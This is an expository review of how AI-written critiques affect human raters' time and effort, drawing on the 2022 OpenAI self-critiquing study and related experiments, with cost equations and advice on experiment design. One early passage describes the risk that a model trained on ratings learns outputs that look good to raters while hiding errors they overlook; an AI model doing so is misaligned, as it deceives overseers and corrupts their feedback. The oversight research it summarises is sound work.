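# Effects of AI critique assistance on rating time and evaluator effort

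## What raters do with AI critiques, and where their time goes

With AI critique assistance, a rater judging an AI model's output also sees a list of AI-written critiques, each briefly describing one alleged flaw, such as a wrong date or a missing event. The rater decides which critiques are correct and gives the verdict. It isn't obvious whether this makes rating faster, because the rater also has to read and check the critiques.

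### The rating task and its purpose

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used a typical setup in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Each rater received a passage of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words), a topic, and a summary of the passage on that topic. Raters were asked to list every flaw in the summary, grade each one from minor to critical, assign it a category such as coverage or accuracy, and rate the whole summary from 1 to 7. Raters in the assisted group also saw up to eight critiques from a language model, and could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and edit it.

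One of their sample items has a critique that is very easy to check. The passage is a story about a quiet king who does everything himself, and a summary of its setting places it in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. The passage ends with the words "Minecraft Steve", so a rater who looks there can accept the critique almost at once.

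Developers collect such ratings partly for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains one model to predict people's judgements, then trains another to produce outputs that score well on those predictions. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes the risk that a model trained this way may learn to produce outputs that look good to raters but contain the kinds of errors they overlook. Ratings are also used to compare finished systems. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, describe a yearly campaign in which human experts evaluate competing translation systems. The resulting ranking helps track progress in the field, and such evaluations inform decisions about which system to deploy.

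AI models can now do some of the rating themselves, but people are still more accurate on some items. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. The AI rater judged factual accuracy correctly 87.7% of the time, against 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. On the 280 sentences where the AI rater had the lowest confidence, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. If an operation sends only such items to people, its raters will spend their time on the hard ones.

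Rating summaries of long texts is expensive because raters must know the source to judge whether a summary is faithful, and a long source takes long to read. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied summaries of whole novels. They considered it infeasible to pay people to read the books just for the rating, so they hired people who had already read them for pleasure. Judging five summaries of one book still took about 11 hours and cost $200, and ratings cost more where only specialists can judge.

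### Where the minutes go

The time per item, from opening one rating task to submitting it, splits into four parts:

T = R + S + m·v + k·w

R is the time the rater spends reading the source and the output, and S is the time spent searching for flaws unaided. The assistant shows m critiques, and the rater takes an average of v minutes to decide whether each one is valid. The rater then records k flaws, taking w minutes for each. Without assistance, m is zero, so the total time spent checking critiques, m·v, is also zero.

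Write S₀, k₀ and w₀ for the unassisted rater and S₁, k₁ and w₁ for the assisted one, and suppose that both spend the same time reading. Subtracting one total from the other gives the condition for a saving:

(S₀ − S₁) + (k₀·w₀ − k₁·w₁) > m·v

AI critiques save time only if they cut more time from searching and recording than checking adds. Each flaw takes less time to record when a button fills in the text, and raters in the OpenAI experiment edited only 15.3% of the critiques they took over. But a rater who records more flaws also has more severities and categories to enter, so total recording time rises if k₁·w₁ is larger than k₀·w₀.

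The numbers in the following table are invented, and all times are in minutes. The assisted rows differ only in the checking cost.

| | R | S | m·v | k·w | Total time | Flaws recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Assisted, v = 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 8 × 0.25 = 2 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Assisted, v = 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 4.8 | 2 |
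| Assisted, v = 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 8 × 0.5 = 4 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 8 | 2 |

If checking each critique takes 15 seconds, an assisted rater finishes in the same six minutes as an unassisted one and records twice as many flaws. The assisted rater spends two fewer minutes searching for flaws and two more checking critiques. If each check takes six seconds, the assisted rater finishes more than a minute sooner than the unassisted one, and if it takes 30 seconds, two minutes later.

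Even if searching and recording took no time, the assisted rater would still need R + m·v, which is four minutes when v is 0.25, so in this example critiques could make rating at most one and a half times as fast. In *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint on measuring the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) derives the general form of this limit, in which the steps a tool cannot shorten cap the speedup of the whole job.

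Raters do not go through the four parts in order. Saunders and colleagues told their raters to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which makes reading and searching hard to tell apart. While checking one critique, a rater may also come across the sentence that settles another, in which case m·v overstates the checking time. The equation is mainly useful for asking which part a difference in total time came from.

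Of the four parts, S depends most on the rater's choice, since a search for flaws has no natural end. Lijo models it with a formula from search theory. If a flaw is there, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the mean time it takes to find. With κ at 5 minutes, the value in Lijo's illustration, three minutes of searching give a 45% chance and one minute gives 18%. The assisted rater in the table, who cut the search from three minutes to one, is therefore less than half as likely to catch a given flaw unaided, and the critiques have to make up the difference. These percentages depend on the assumed exponential curve, but a shorter search lowers the chance under any curve where more searching finds more flaws.

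### Time saved, effort redirected, effort added

Critique assistance can save time, redirect effort, or add effort. It saves time when raters spend less time per item. It redirects effort when the total time stays about the same but raters spend less of it searching and more of it checking and recording, as in the six-minute example. It adds effort when the total time rises.

One study of translation ratings measured how AI assistance redirected raters' effort. Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in German translations and then score them. In the assisted version, software based on GPT-4 had already marked suspected errors, and the translators could delete, change or add marks. The time per segment fell only from 58 to 52 seconds, while the number of marked errors per segment rose from 0.45 to 1.63. The software alone had proposed 1.51, so nearly all of the increase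 could have come from marks that the translators left in place. The study's main reported result is a fall from 71 to 31 seconds per marked error. Dividing 52 seconds by 1.63 marks gives a figure close to 31, but the same division for the unassisted group gives about 129 seconds. The 71 must therefore have been averaged differently, and the change in time per segment is the safer number to use. In OpenAI's 2022 summary experiment, raters also recorded more flaws in about the same time.

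A more recent project aimed to reduce search time. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human verdicts on AI-written critiques, AI judges first marked suspected errors in step-by-step records of AI agents at work. Human annotators then reviewed only the records with at least one marked error, which spared them from repeating the original evaluation on the rest. In the equation, this pushes S towards zero and leaves the annotator with m·v. Errors in unmarked records go unfound, which the project openly accepted because it prioritized the precision of the judges' critiques over their recall (the share of all errors that they catch).

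This is why a shorter time per item can't be counted as a gain until someone checks which flaws the raters missed. Lijo distinguishes time saved from time moved, for example from the person who skips a check to whoever later finds the mistake. If a rater's task drops from six minutes to four, but each missed flaw later takes ten minutes to deal with, the operation may have saved no time.

Added effort can also be worthwhile. In a 2025 study by Goh and colleagues, one of the published results Lijo collects, physicians with AI assistance took 119 seconds longer per case and scored 6.5% higher on their reasoning. Reasoning about a patient's case differs from rating, but someone running a rating operation might well accept a similar trade, at least for items where missing a flaw has serious consequences.

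### Is checking a flaw easier than finding it?

Saunders and colleagues state openly that critique assistance relies on the assumption that judging the help is easier than judging the output itself. Their example is a bug in a program, which is easier to verify once somebody has pointed it out than to find. In the equation, v must be small compared with the search it replaces.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, base a general theory of AI advice on the same condition, that the explanation lets a person verify the advice. Someone told only that a maze has a solution must trust the AI model or solve the maze themselves, but they can check a path the model has drawn by following it. In a table of 29 published results, Fok and Weld found only five cases in which the explanation allowed this kind of checking. People and AI together did better than either alone in all five.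 They did not in 21 of the other cases, and the remaining three were unclear. Fok and Weld classified the cases themselves after the results had been published, which weakens the evidence somewhat, and the table covers the quality of decisions but not their speed.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that measured time in minutes. It gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. Participants judged two worked answers to a question at one stage and two critiques of such answers at the next. People wrote all of these answers and critiques. Accuracy was higher at the later stage in all five subjects. Time fell in four of them, most of all in Chinese reading comprehension, from 13.9 to 10.3 minutes, but rose in mathematics from 14.6 to 15.5. When language models wrote the answers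 and critiques, on harder questions, the results were mixed. With a small model, participants took about a minute longer over the critiques in mathematics and half a minute longer in English. With a larger model, the mathematics time fell from 25.4 to 21.3 minutes. Each critique in this study was a full argument about two answers, so these figures do not give a value of v for a one-line comment. They suggest that the assumption often holds, but less reliably where following the critique means redoing the calculation.

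Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* is about tasks that are easier to check than to do, but it also lists exceptions. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to verify as to do, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. How long a critique takes to check depends on how much of the source the rater has to consult. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. One of them singled out an AI-written critique of a paper's internal consistency as especially damaging, and a reader could verify all of it from the manuscript alone.

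At the other extreme, a rater can check some critiques only by going through the whole source. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a human annotator rejected a summary's claim that a character named Patricia confronts another named June, because Patricia never does so. If a rater had received the same objection as an AI critique, one page showing the confrontation would be enough to dismiss it, but a rater who did not know the book would have to read all of it to confirm the objection. Critiques about omissions work the other way round. A rater who finds the supposedly omitted event has confirmed that the source contains it, while one who suspects that the event never happens has to keep looking.

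Kim and colleagues' annotators judged about 121 claims per book in 11 hours, or a little over five minutes per claim, even though they had already read the book. That time includes writing down reasons and finding quotations, so a yes-or-no judgment alone would be quicker. Still, at five minutes each, eight critiques would take a rater 40 minutes to check. Zouhar and colleagues assumed that deleting a false alarm is faster than scanning for missed errors, which was reasonable because their segments averaged 18 words. With a long source, a rater can spend as long checking a false alarm as on the search that the critique was meant to replace.

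Even when critiques are quick to check, they also leave some of the search undone. Fok and Weld point out that finding a wrong path through the maze does not prove that no right one exists. Similarly, a rater who rejects all eight critiques of a summary still does not know whether it contains a flaw that none of them mentioned. Unless the rater trusts the critiques to have covered everything, S stays above zero.

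## Measuring rating time and effort

Measuring whether critiques save time requires comparing rating times with and without them. Everyday logs are a poor basis for this comparison. If raters choose when to open the critiques, they will probably do so on long or confusing items, which will make the critiques seem to slow them down.

### Setting up the comparison

Random assignment solves this problem. For each item, the experimenter picks two raters who have never seen the source and tosses a coin to decide which one gets the critiques. Every item then appears once in each condition, so a batch of unusually long texts can't all end up in one condition. The ratings must come from different people, since anyone who has just rated an item knows the source and will read it faster the second time. Saunders and colleagues followed most of this procedure. They gave each task to six raters, one for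 each combination of summary type and assistance, and reassigned it if a rater had seen the text before. They do not mention random assignment, though, so the faster raters may have worked more often in one condition.

Practice can also distort the result. Jain and colleagues ran several waves of fact-checking with the same pool of raters, whose unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the third. An experimenter who collected the unassisted ratings first and the assisted ones months later would wrongly attribute any improvement from practice to the critiques. For their second wave, the researchers split the pool into ten non-overlapping groups, one of which worked unassisted. They did not reuse the earlier unassisted ratings, partly because performance may vary with the time of day or week.

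Alternatively, each rater can work both with and without critiques, with half the raters starting in each condition. Differences between slow and fast raters then cancel out, and the experiment needs fewer ratings. But a rater who has read fifty critiques may keep looking for the same kinds of flaws when working unaided, which would make the assistance look less useful than it is.

If each rater works for one hour, faster raters complete more items and have more weight in the average. Jain and colleagues therefore analysed only the first 28 tasks per rater in the first wave and the first 42 in the second.

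### What each measure hides

Time per item determines what a rating costs, but a short time can mean that the rater submitted without reading. It also does not show how much of the time the rater spent searching for flaws and how much checking critiques. To separate the two, the rating tool has to log when the rater opens, accepts or rejects each critique. These logs give a rough value of v, the checking time per critique.

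Elapsed time also includes interruptions, such as phone calls. Active time excludes them, but measuring it requires a rule for deciding when someone is working. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed its staff's sessions with coding agents by counting every ten-minute window with at least one typed message, and only once if several sessions overlapped. That rule would not suit rating well, because many ratings take less than ten minutes and raters type little while they read. A rating tool would need windows of perhaps 30 seconds and would have to count scrolling and clicks, and it would still record a rater who stops to think as idle.

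Flaws found per minute can rise even when rating gets slower. In the last row of the earlier table, the rater records one flaw in six minutes without assistance and two flaws in eight minutes with it. The rate rises from 0.17 to 0.25 flaws per minute, but each item takes a third longer. The measure also gives the same weight to a trivial flaw, a critical flaw and a false alarm that the rater accepted.

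When the experimenter knows the right answers, speed and accuracy can be combined by counting correct ratings per rater-hour. In the first wave of the fact-checking study, raters completed 25.2 ratings per hour at 75.1% accuracy, or about 19 correct ratings per hour. But a rater who guessed on 60 sentences an hour and got half of them right would score 30, so the measure can mislead unless accuracy is reported with it.

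None of these figures measures how hard the work felt. Researchers usually measure this with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire developed at NASA in the 1980s. It asks people to rate a task they have just done on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also compare the scales in pairs, choosing which of the two contributed more to the workload, and these choices set the weights in the total score. Many researchers skip this step and take an unweighted average of the ratings.

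Reported effort can change without a similar change in time. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, randomly assigned people to do short everyday tasks, such as sums and one-sentence summaries, alone or with a chatbot. On a seven-point version of the scale, reported effort was 2.36 without the chatbot and 1.74 with it, but people with the chatbot were only 7.5 seconds faster, a difference that could be due to chance. If critiques had the same effect on raters, they might be worth providing just because they make the work feel easier. However, a lower score may also mean that raters have stopped checking, and only their detection rate can show whether they have. Raters should fill in the questionnaire after a block of items, with the timer off, because answering six questions after every item would noticeably lengthen a six-minute task.

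### Measured and perceived time

Raters' own estimates of whether critiques save them time could be far off, though they are much easier to collect than timings. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and a simulated coin toss decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and estimated afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks with AI actually took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

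On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the programmers' slowdown was 24% by their own time reports and 25% by the length of the recordings. So they knew roughly how long a task had taken, but they misjudged how long it would have taken under the other condition. Raters who are asked whether critiques save time also have to estimate how long their work would have taken under the other condition.

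Yu and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026. People expected the chatbot to cut a task from 99 seconds to 43.3, while those who did the tasks took 93.7 seconds alone and 86.2 with it. Nearly all of the error was in the predictions for working with the chatbot. Much of the actual time with the chatbot went on writing prompts, which raters who receive ready-made critiques don't have to do, so the gap may not be the same size for rating.

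The 19% slowdown is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for ten of the original programmers (the interval runs from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for 47 new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR considers these figures unreliable because some programmers declined to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. In a rating experiment, the experimenter can avoid the second problem by choosing the items. Raters can still quit or skip items, so the experimenter should count how many do so in each condition.

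Surveys are still useful for learning what raters dislike about the critiques. METR (2026), discussing its own survey of AI use, calls such surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. It says their worst problem is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

### Analysing the times

Rating times are skewed because most ratings take a few minutes and a few take much longer. Suppose that 99 ratings take six minutes each and the hundredth takes 56 because the rater went to lunch. The mean rises to 6.5 minutes, an increase of 8% that could hide most of a real saving. Averaging the logarithms of the times and converting back reduces that increase to about 2%. Logarithms also suit the likely effect of critiques, which is to save a similar proportion of the time on each item, and so more minutes on long items than on short ones.

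Becker and colleagues used a regression of this kind:

log T = α + β·A + γ·log D + ε

T is the time for one task, A is 1 with assistance and 0 without, D measures difficulty, and ε is the remaining variation. The percentage change in time is exp(β) − 1, so a β of −0.105 means a 10% cut. In the programming study, D was each programmer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI, collected before random assignment. The tasks assigned to AI happened to be somewhat harder by these forecasts, so the regression reduced the estimated slowdown from 34% in the raw averages to 19%. In a rating experiment, D could be the length of the source or the average time that unassisted raters needed for the item in a pilot. When the same people rate many items, the model also needs a term for each rater, or its error margins will be too narrow.

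Analyzing rating times on a log scale can hide an increase in total time. Suppose that three unassisted ratings take six minutes each and three assisted ones take 4, 4 and 12 minutes. The log analysis shows a 4% saving because the typical rating got shorter, but the total rises from 18 minutes to 20. Estimating labor costs therefore requires the ordinary mean as well.

An analyst also has to decide which times to exclude. Saunders and colleagues dropped times of more than an hour as probable breaks or timer faults, and Jain and colleagues used the same limit. This limit is lenient for ratings that take about six minutes, because a 20-minute break stays in the data. A stricter limit would catch more breaks but would also remove slow, careful ratings, especially from the slower condition. The analyst should set the limit before seeing the results, report how many ratings it removes in each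 condition, and repeat the analysis with other limits.

Subtracting all idle time can also mislead. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and found that programmers spent a somewhat larger share of their time idle when they could use AI. If assistance causes some of that idleness, for instance because people get distracted while waiting for output, those minutes should count toward the measured task time.

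### The trouble with controlling for flaws found

Assisted raters usually record more flaws, and each takes time to enter. It therefore seems fair to compare ratings with the same number of flaws, and Saunders and colleagues report that any effect of assistance on time goes away when they control for this number. But the number of flaws is itself a result of the assistance. Adjusting for it can produce a saving where none exists, as in this invented example:

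| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Quick rater | 4 minutes, 1 flaw | 4 minutes, 2 flaws |
| Careful rater | 8 minutes, 2 flaws | 8 minutes, 3 flaws |
| Average | 6 minutes, 1.5 flaws | 6 minutes, 2.5 flaws |

Adjusting for the number of flaws found can make critique assistance appear to save time when it doesn't. For example, a careful rater might find two flaws in eight minutes without assistance, while a quick rater finds one in four. If critiques help each of them find one more flaw without changing their times, a comparison of ratings with exactly two flaws matches the careful rater's unassisted rating with the quick rater's assisted one, and assistance appears to halve the time. This bias towards a time saving arises whenever slower raters find more flaws and assistance helps raters find more. The adjustment also leaves out the time raters spend recording the additional flaws,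 which the operation has to pay for.

Analysts run the same risk when they select ratings by what happened after random assignment. *The efficiency-gain illusion* excludes incorrect and low-quality answers, which were 4.74% of answers from people working alone and 2.32% of answers from people with the chatbot. The effect is probably small at these rates. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a 20% time saving among participants who completed the tasks. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, the two groups of finishers are no longer alike. It is safer to compare everyone as assigned, adjust only for things fixed before assignment, such as the length of the source, and report the number of flaws as a separate result.

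### Pay and instructions

Saunders and colleagues paid their raters by the hour and told them to take enough time to cover all possible critiques of a summary at least 90% of the time. Raters gained nothing by finishing early, and those who found the obvious flaws quickly were supposed to keep looking. Time per item could therefore easily stay the same even if AI critiques made much faster rating possible. The experiment can show what happens to rating time when raters aim for thoroughness, but not how quickly they could reach an adequate verdict.

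Raters in the fact-checking study also earned an hourly rate and were instructed to put quality before quantity and spend more time on fewer tasks. A bonus for accuracy slowed them further.

Payment per item encourages raters to rush. The quickest way through eight critiques is to accept or reject them all unread, so a time saving measured under per-item pay may come from careless work unless planted flaws or some other check would expose it. Pay also affects who takes part. METR cut its rate from $150 to $50 an hour between its two programming experiments and believes this contributed to the refusals to take part.

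Task instructions also affect rating time. A rater who must list every flaw has to read all the critiques and then keep searching. A rater who only has to decide whether a summary is fit to publish may stop at the first serious flaw, which a good critique could help them find several minutes sooner. A rating operation should therefore test critiques under its usual pay and instructions, and keep both identical across conditions. If it is considering changing the pay or instructions, it can randomly assign raters to the old or new version as well. Time limits, which make raters stop more directly, need a separate experiment.

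### How many ratings the comparison needs

Small savings in time are hard to detect. The usual standard is 80% power at 5% significance. This means that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. For log times, the number of independent ratings per condition is

n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·σ² / β²

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and stand for the significance level and the power. Assume that σ, the standard deviation of log time, is 0.6. With a typical time of six minutes, about two thirds of ratings would then take between 3.3 and 10.9 minutes. For a 10% cut, β is the logarithm of 0.9, or −0.105, and n comes to about 510.

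For a detection rate that rises from p₀ to p₁, the formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)²·[p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Saunders and colleagues measured a rise from 27% to 45% in how often raters found planted flaws. An experiment needs about 108 ratings per condition to detect a rise of that size. At six minutes per rating, this detection experiment takes about 22 rater-hours, and the timing experiment takes about 102. With only 108 ratings per condition, an experimenter could reliably detect a cut of about 20% in rating time, but not a 10% cut.

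Published trials have produced imprecise estimates of the time AI assistance saves. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), AI assistance cut less educated participants' time by 0.961 minutes from 10.697 minutes (9%), an effect significant only at the 10% level. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) estimated a 21% cut among 96 Google engineers but described their confidence interval as large.

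The figure of 510 assumes independent ratings, but ratings by the same person resemble each other. If each rater works in only one condition and rates ten items, and differences between raters account for a fifth of the variation in log time, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 1,430 ratings per condition. A measure of difficulty that correlates at 0.6 with log time explains 36% of the variance, so adjusting for it would reduce the 510 to about 330. In the METR trial, programmers' forecasts correlated with actual times at about 0.6.

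A nonsignificant difference in rating time does not show that the time stayed the same. With 108 independent ratings per condition and identical average log times, the 95% confidence interval would still run from 15% faster to 17% slower. With 510 ratings per condition, it would run from about 7% faster to 8% slower. Before claiming that critiques leave rating time unchanged, an experimenter should decide how large a change would matter to the budget and collect enough ratings to rule it out.

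## What happened to rating time when critiques of summaries were added

In a 2022 OpenAI experiment by Saunders and colleagues, raters who saw eight AI critiques of a summary took about as long per summary as raters who saw none, but recorded more flaws. Smaller tests in the same project found signs of faster rating when raters saw four critiques instead of eight, when the tool highlighted the relevant text, and when raters only had to choose the better of two summaries.

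### How the experiment worked

For each passage and topic, raters judged three kinds of summary: one by OpenAI's best model at the time, an honest one by a human writer, and a misleading one in which the same writer planted a flaw. The instructions asked writers for a clear error that readers would take a long time to recognise, such as contradicting a detail that was hard to find or leaving out an important one that was easy to overlook. The writers also described the flaws they had planted, so the researchers knew what the raters should find.

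The model that wrote the summaries also wrote eight critiques of each one, with varying temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. The researchers removed duplicates and sorted the rest by the model's estimate of how likely a person was to find each critique valid and helpful. Raters saw this score next to each critique. They could have saved time by ignoring low-scoring critiques, but in the published samples they accepted some that the model had scored at only 0.04 and 0.09.

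Raters had no time limit and were told to list nearly all the flaws, so each decided when to stop. The researchers chose long passages because they expected critiques to help more with them.

One published sample uses a passage about the duties of two institutions in Azerbaijan. In the misleading summary, the Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offences by judges, though the passage gives it no authority over them. The unassisted rater recorded two omissions but missed this planted error. The assisted rater accepted an AI critique that explicitly described it.

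### More flaws in about the same time

Assisted raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time and unassisted raters 27% of the time, each with a standard error of 5 points. The 18-point difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the raters' other criticisms were valid. Assisted raters recorded 0.96 valid flaws per summary and unassisted raters 0.62, with standard errors of 0.09 and 0.07. The share of recorded flaws that were valid was similar, at 71% with assistance and 73% without. Because assisted raters recorded more flaws overall, these percentages imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. If somebody has to follow up every recorded flaw, checking the extra invalid ones would take time that the rating tool does not measure.

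Raters recorded at least one flaw in the model's summaries 78% of the time with assistance and 54% without. The mean score on the 1-to-7 scale was 4.9 with assistance and 5.6 without. These summaries had no planted flaws and no agreed correct score, so it is hard to say whether the lower scores were more accurate. One summary lists the duties of the Isle of Man Treasury. The unassisted rater gave it 7, while the assisted rater accepted the critique that it did not call the Treasury the government's finance department and gave it 5, which seems harsh. In another sample, an assisted rater recorded a critical error but still gave the summary 7, presumably by mistake.

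Assisted raters recorded about 50% more flaws than unassisted raters. They took most of these from the AI critiques, and the number they took was about the same as the number unassisted raters found on their own. Assisted raters must therefore have written only about half as many of their own flaws as unassisted raters did. This fits with critiques shifting effort from searching to checking, but it doesn't prove that assisted raters searched less, because the critiques had already listed some of the flaws they would have found themselves.

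### Rating times with no, four and eight critiques

Assisted raters took slightly longer in the main experiment, which Saunders and colleagues attribute to the raters writing down more flaws. The table shows average times in minutes from an earlier test in the same project. The margins are standard errors, and the last column divides the average time by the average number of flaws.

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws recorded per summary | Minutes per flaw recorded |
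|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 8.5 |
| Four | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 5.5 |
| Eight | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 1.31 ± 0.08 | 4.8 |

With eight critiques, raters spent practically the same time per summary as with none, but more than 40% less time per flaw recorded. Collecting 1,000 ratings would therefore take about as many paid hours either way.

With four critiques, raters were 0.45 minutes faster, or about 7%. The standard error of that difference is

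√(0.31² + 0.27²) ≈ 0.41 minutes

if the groups are independent. The saving is then only about 1.1 standard errors. If four critiques had no effect on time at all, a difference at least this large in one direction or the other would still turn up in more than a quarter of such experiments. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 minutes faster to 0.4 minutes slower. Saunders and colleagues themselves only write that rating was "possibly faster", and the table does not establish more than that.

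The result for eight critiques is also less precise than the nearly identical averages suggest. Its 95% interval extends about 0.8 minutes in each direction, or 13% of the unassisted time. A true saving or slowdown of 10% could easily have gone unnoticed.

By contrast, the increase in recorded flaws is well beyond chance, at 3.7 standard errors for four critiques and about 6 for eight. Going from four to eight critiques added 0.25 flaws and 0.44 minutes, or about 1.8 minutes per additional flaw. That would be far less than the unassisted 8.5 minutes, but the 0.44-minute increase is no more certain than the time saving from four critiques. Saunders and colleagues also do not report how often raters with four critiques found planted flaws, so even if the time saving is real, its effect on detection is unclear.

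OpenAI's announcement gives a longer time of about 10 minutes to evaluate a summary. According to the paper, raters took "up to around ten minutes", so ten is probably closer to a maximum than an average, and six minutes is the better figure for planning a similar task. The six-minute figure also suggests that many raters did not read the whole passage. At a typical speed of about 240 words a minute, reading the shortest passages in full would take around six minutes and the longest around twelve, not counting time spent writing.

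### How much time an extra flaw takes

In the main experiment, each additional flaw recorded was associated with about one more minute of rating time. If raters spent that whole minute recording the flaw, it would be w in the time equation. Based on the table, unassisted raters would then have spent about 0.7 minutes recording flaws and 5.5 minutes reading and searching. Raters with eight critiques would have spent 1.3 minutes recording flaws and just under five minutes on everything else, including checking the critiques.

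Checking the critiques must therefore have replaced some of the reading and searching. If raters needed ten seconds to check each of the eight critiques, or 1.3 minutes in total, they would have spent about 1.9 minutes less on reading and searching than the unassisted group. The ten seconds are a guess, but any realistic checking time would have left less of the six minutes for reading and searching.

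One minute per flaw is probably too high an estimate of recording time alone. Raters who search for longer tend to find more flaws, so the extra minute includes some of their searching, and copying a critique with a button takes only seconds. If recording a flaw took 15 seconds, the reduction in reading and searching would be about 1.5 minutes. These estimates also treat the averages in the table as exact, which they are not.

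*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a similar link between time and corrections in a related task. People reviewed annotations that an AI system had supposedly suggested, some with errors the researchers had planted. Those who took longer were more accurate, made more corrections and left fewer errors uncorrected, but they also made more unnecessary corrections. If the same is true of raters checking critiques, some of the flaws that slower raters add to their lists will not be real.

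### Highlighting the relevant text

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether quotations would help raters check critiques. They retrained the model to support each critique with quotations from the summary, the passage or both. When a rater clicked on a critique, the tool highlighted its quotations, and buttons let the rater jump to them in the text. The quotations did not change the number of flaws raters found, but saved them a little under a minute per summary.

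The saving of 0.9 minutes is about 15% of a six-minute rating, or at least seven seconds for each of up to eight critiques. The researchers do not give an error margin for it. If they measured these times as precisely as the ones in the table, the saving would be a little over two standard errors, which is stronger evidence than there is for showing four critiques.

Much simpler software saved almost as much time by highlighting the longest strings of characters shared by a critique and the text. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from finding the right place in the text quickly, which reduces the checking effort v, and less from choosing good supporting evidence. An operation can try text matching without training a model, but it will not work for every critique. For example, the critique that the story about the quiet king is set in a video game has no useful words in common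 with "Minecraft Steve", the phrase that confirms it.

### Choosing between summaries was faster

Before asking raters to list flaws, Saunders and colleagues tested critiques with raters who judged which of several summaries was better. The critiques made raters faster at this task, but the researchers do not report by how much.

The researchers also wanted to show that critiques made individual raters more accurate, as measured against the combined judgement of five unassisted raters. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, while the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been noise. They gave up on the task because it took much more effort and many more ratings to see any effect.

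By a rough calculation, such a test could require about 14,000 ratings. Raters agreed with each other on comparisons of summaries about 75% of the time. If every pair has a right answer and raters make independent mistakes, a single rater is right about 85% of the time. To detect a rise from 85% to 88% with the usual 80% power, an experimenter would need about 2,000 comparisons per condition, or 4,000 across the two conditions. Each pair would also need five more ratings to establish the right answer, which adds 10,000 if both conditions use the same pairs.

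Five unassisted raters are also a poor reference for flaws that most people miss. In the later experiment, a single unassisted rater found a planted flaw 27% of the time. If raters miss such flaws independently, a majority of five would find a given flaw only about 13% of the time. An assisted rater who notices the flaw and prefers the other summary could then be counted as wrong. This reference therefore probably underestimates the benefit of critiques where they are most useful.

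The two tasks probably differ in speed because raters can stop sooner when choosing between summaries than when listing flaws. In one published sample, the passage says that soldiers came to take away a girl's father, but the misleading summary says they took her mother. A rater choosing between this summary and an accurate one can stop after confirming a single critique, while a rater listing flaws has to write this one down and keep going.

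So critiques have more opportunity to save time when a task ends with a choice than when it ends because the rater stops finding flaws. However, the two tests came from different stages of the project, and other differences between them may help explain the gap in time saved. The result for model-written critiques shows no sign that the faster choices were less accurate, but it is too noisy to rule out a small loss of accuracy.

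The most informative test would measure speed and accuracy together, with accuracy judged by people who have read the passage carefully. Comparing summaries was an attempt at this. Planting flaws takes less work, because one careful writer can supply the right answer for each item. If the six-minute averages also apply to the misleading summaries, unassisted raters found about 2.6 planted flaws per hour and raters with eight critiques found about 4.3. The exact figures are uncertain because they combine times from one test with detection rates from another, but the improvement comes almost entirely from better detection, not speed.

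### How much depended on the critic and the task

The critic model had learned from critiques written by people in the same pool as the raters. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that they were essentially using the model to make their raters more careful. They also thought the model was unlikely to produce critiques that none of these people could have written. Raters were therefore checking familiar kinds of objections, which was probably quick. A critic that finds subtler flaws, or explains them at greater length, could take more effort to check and make rating slower.

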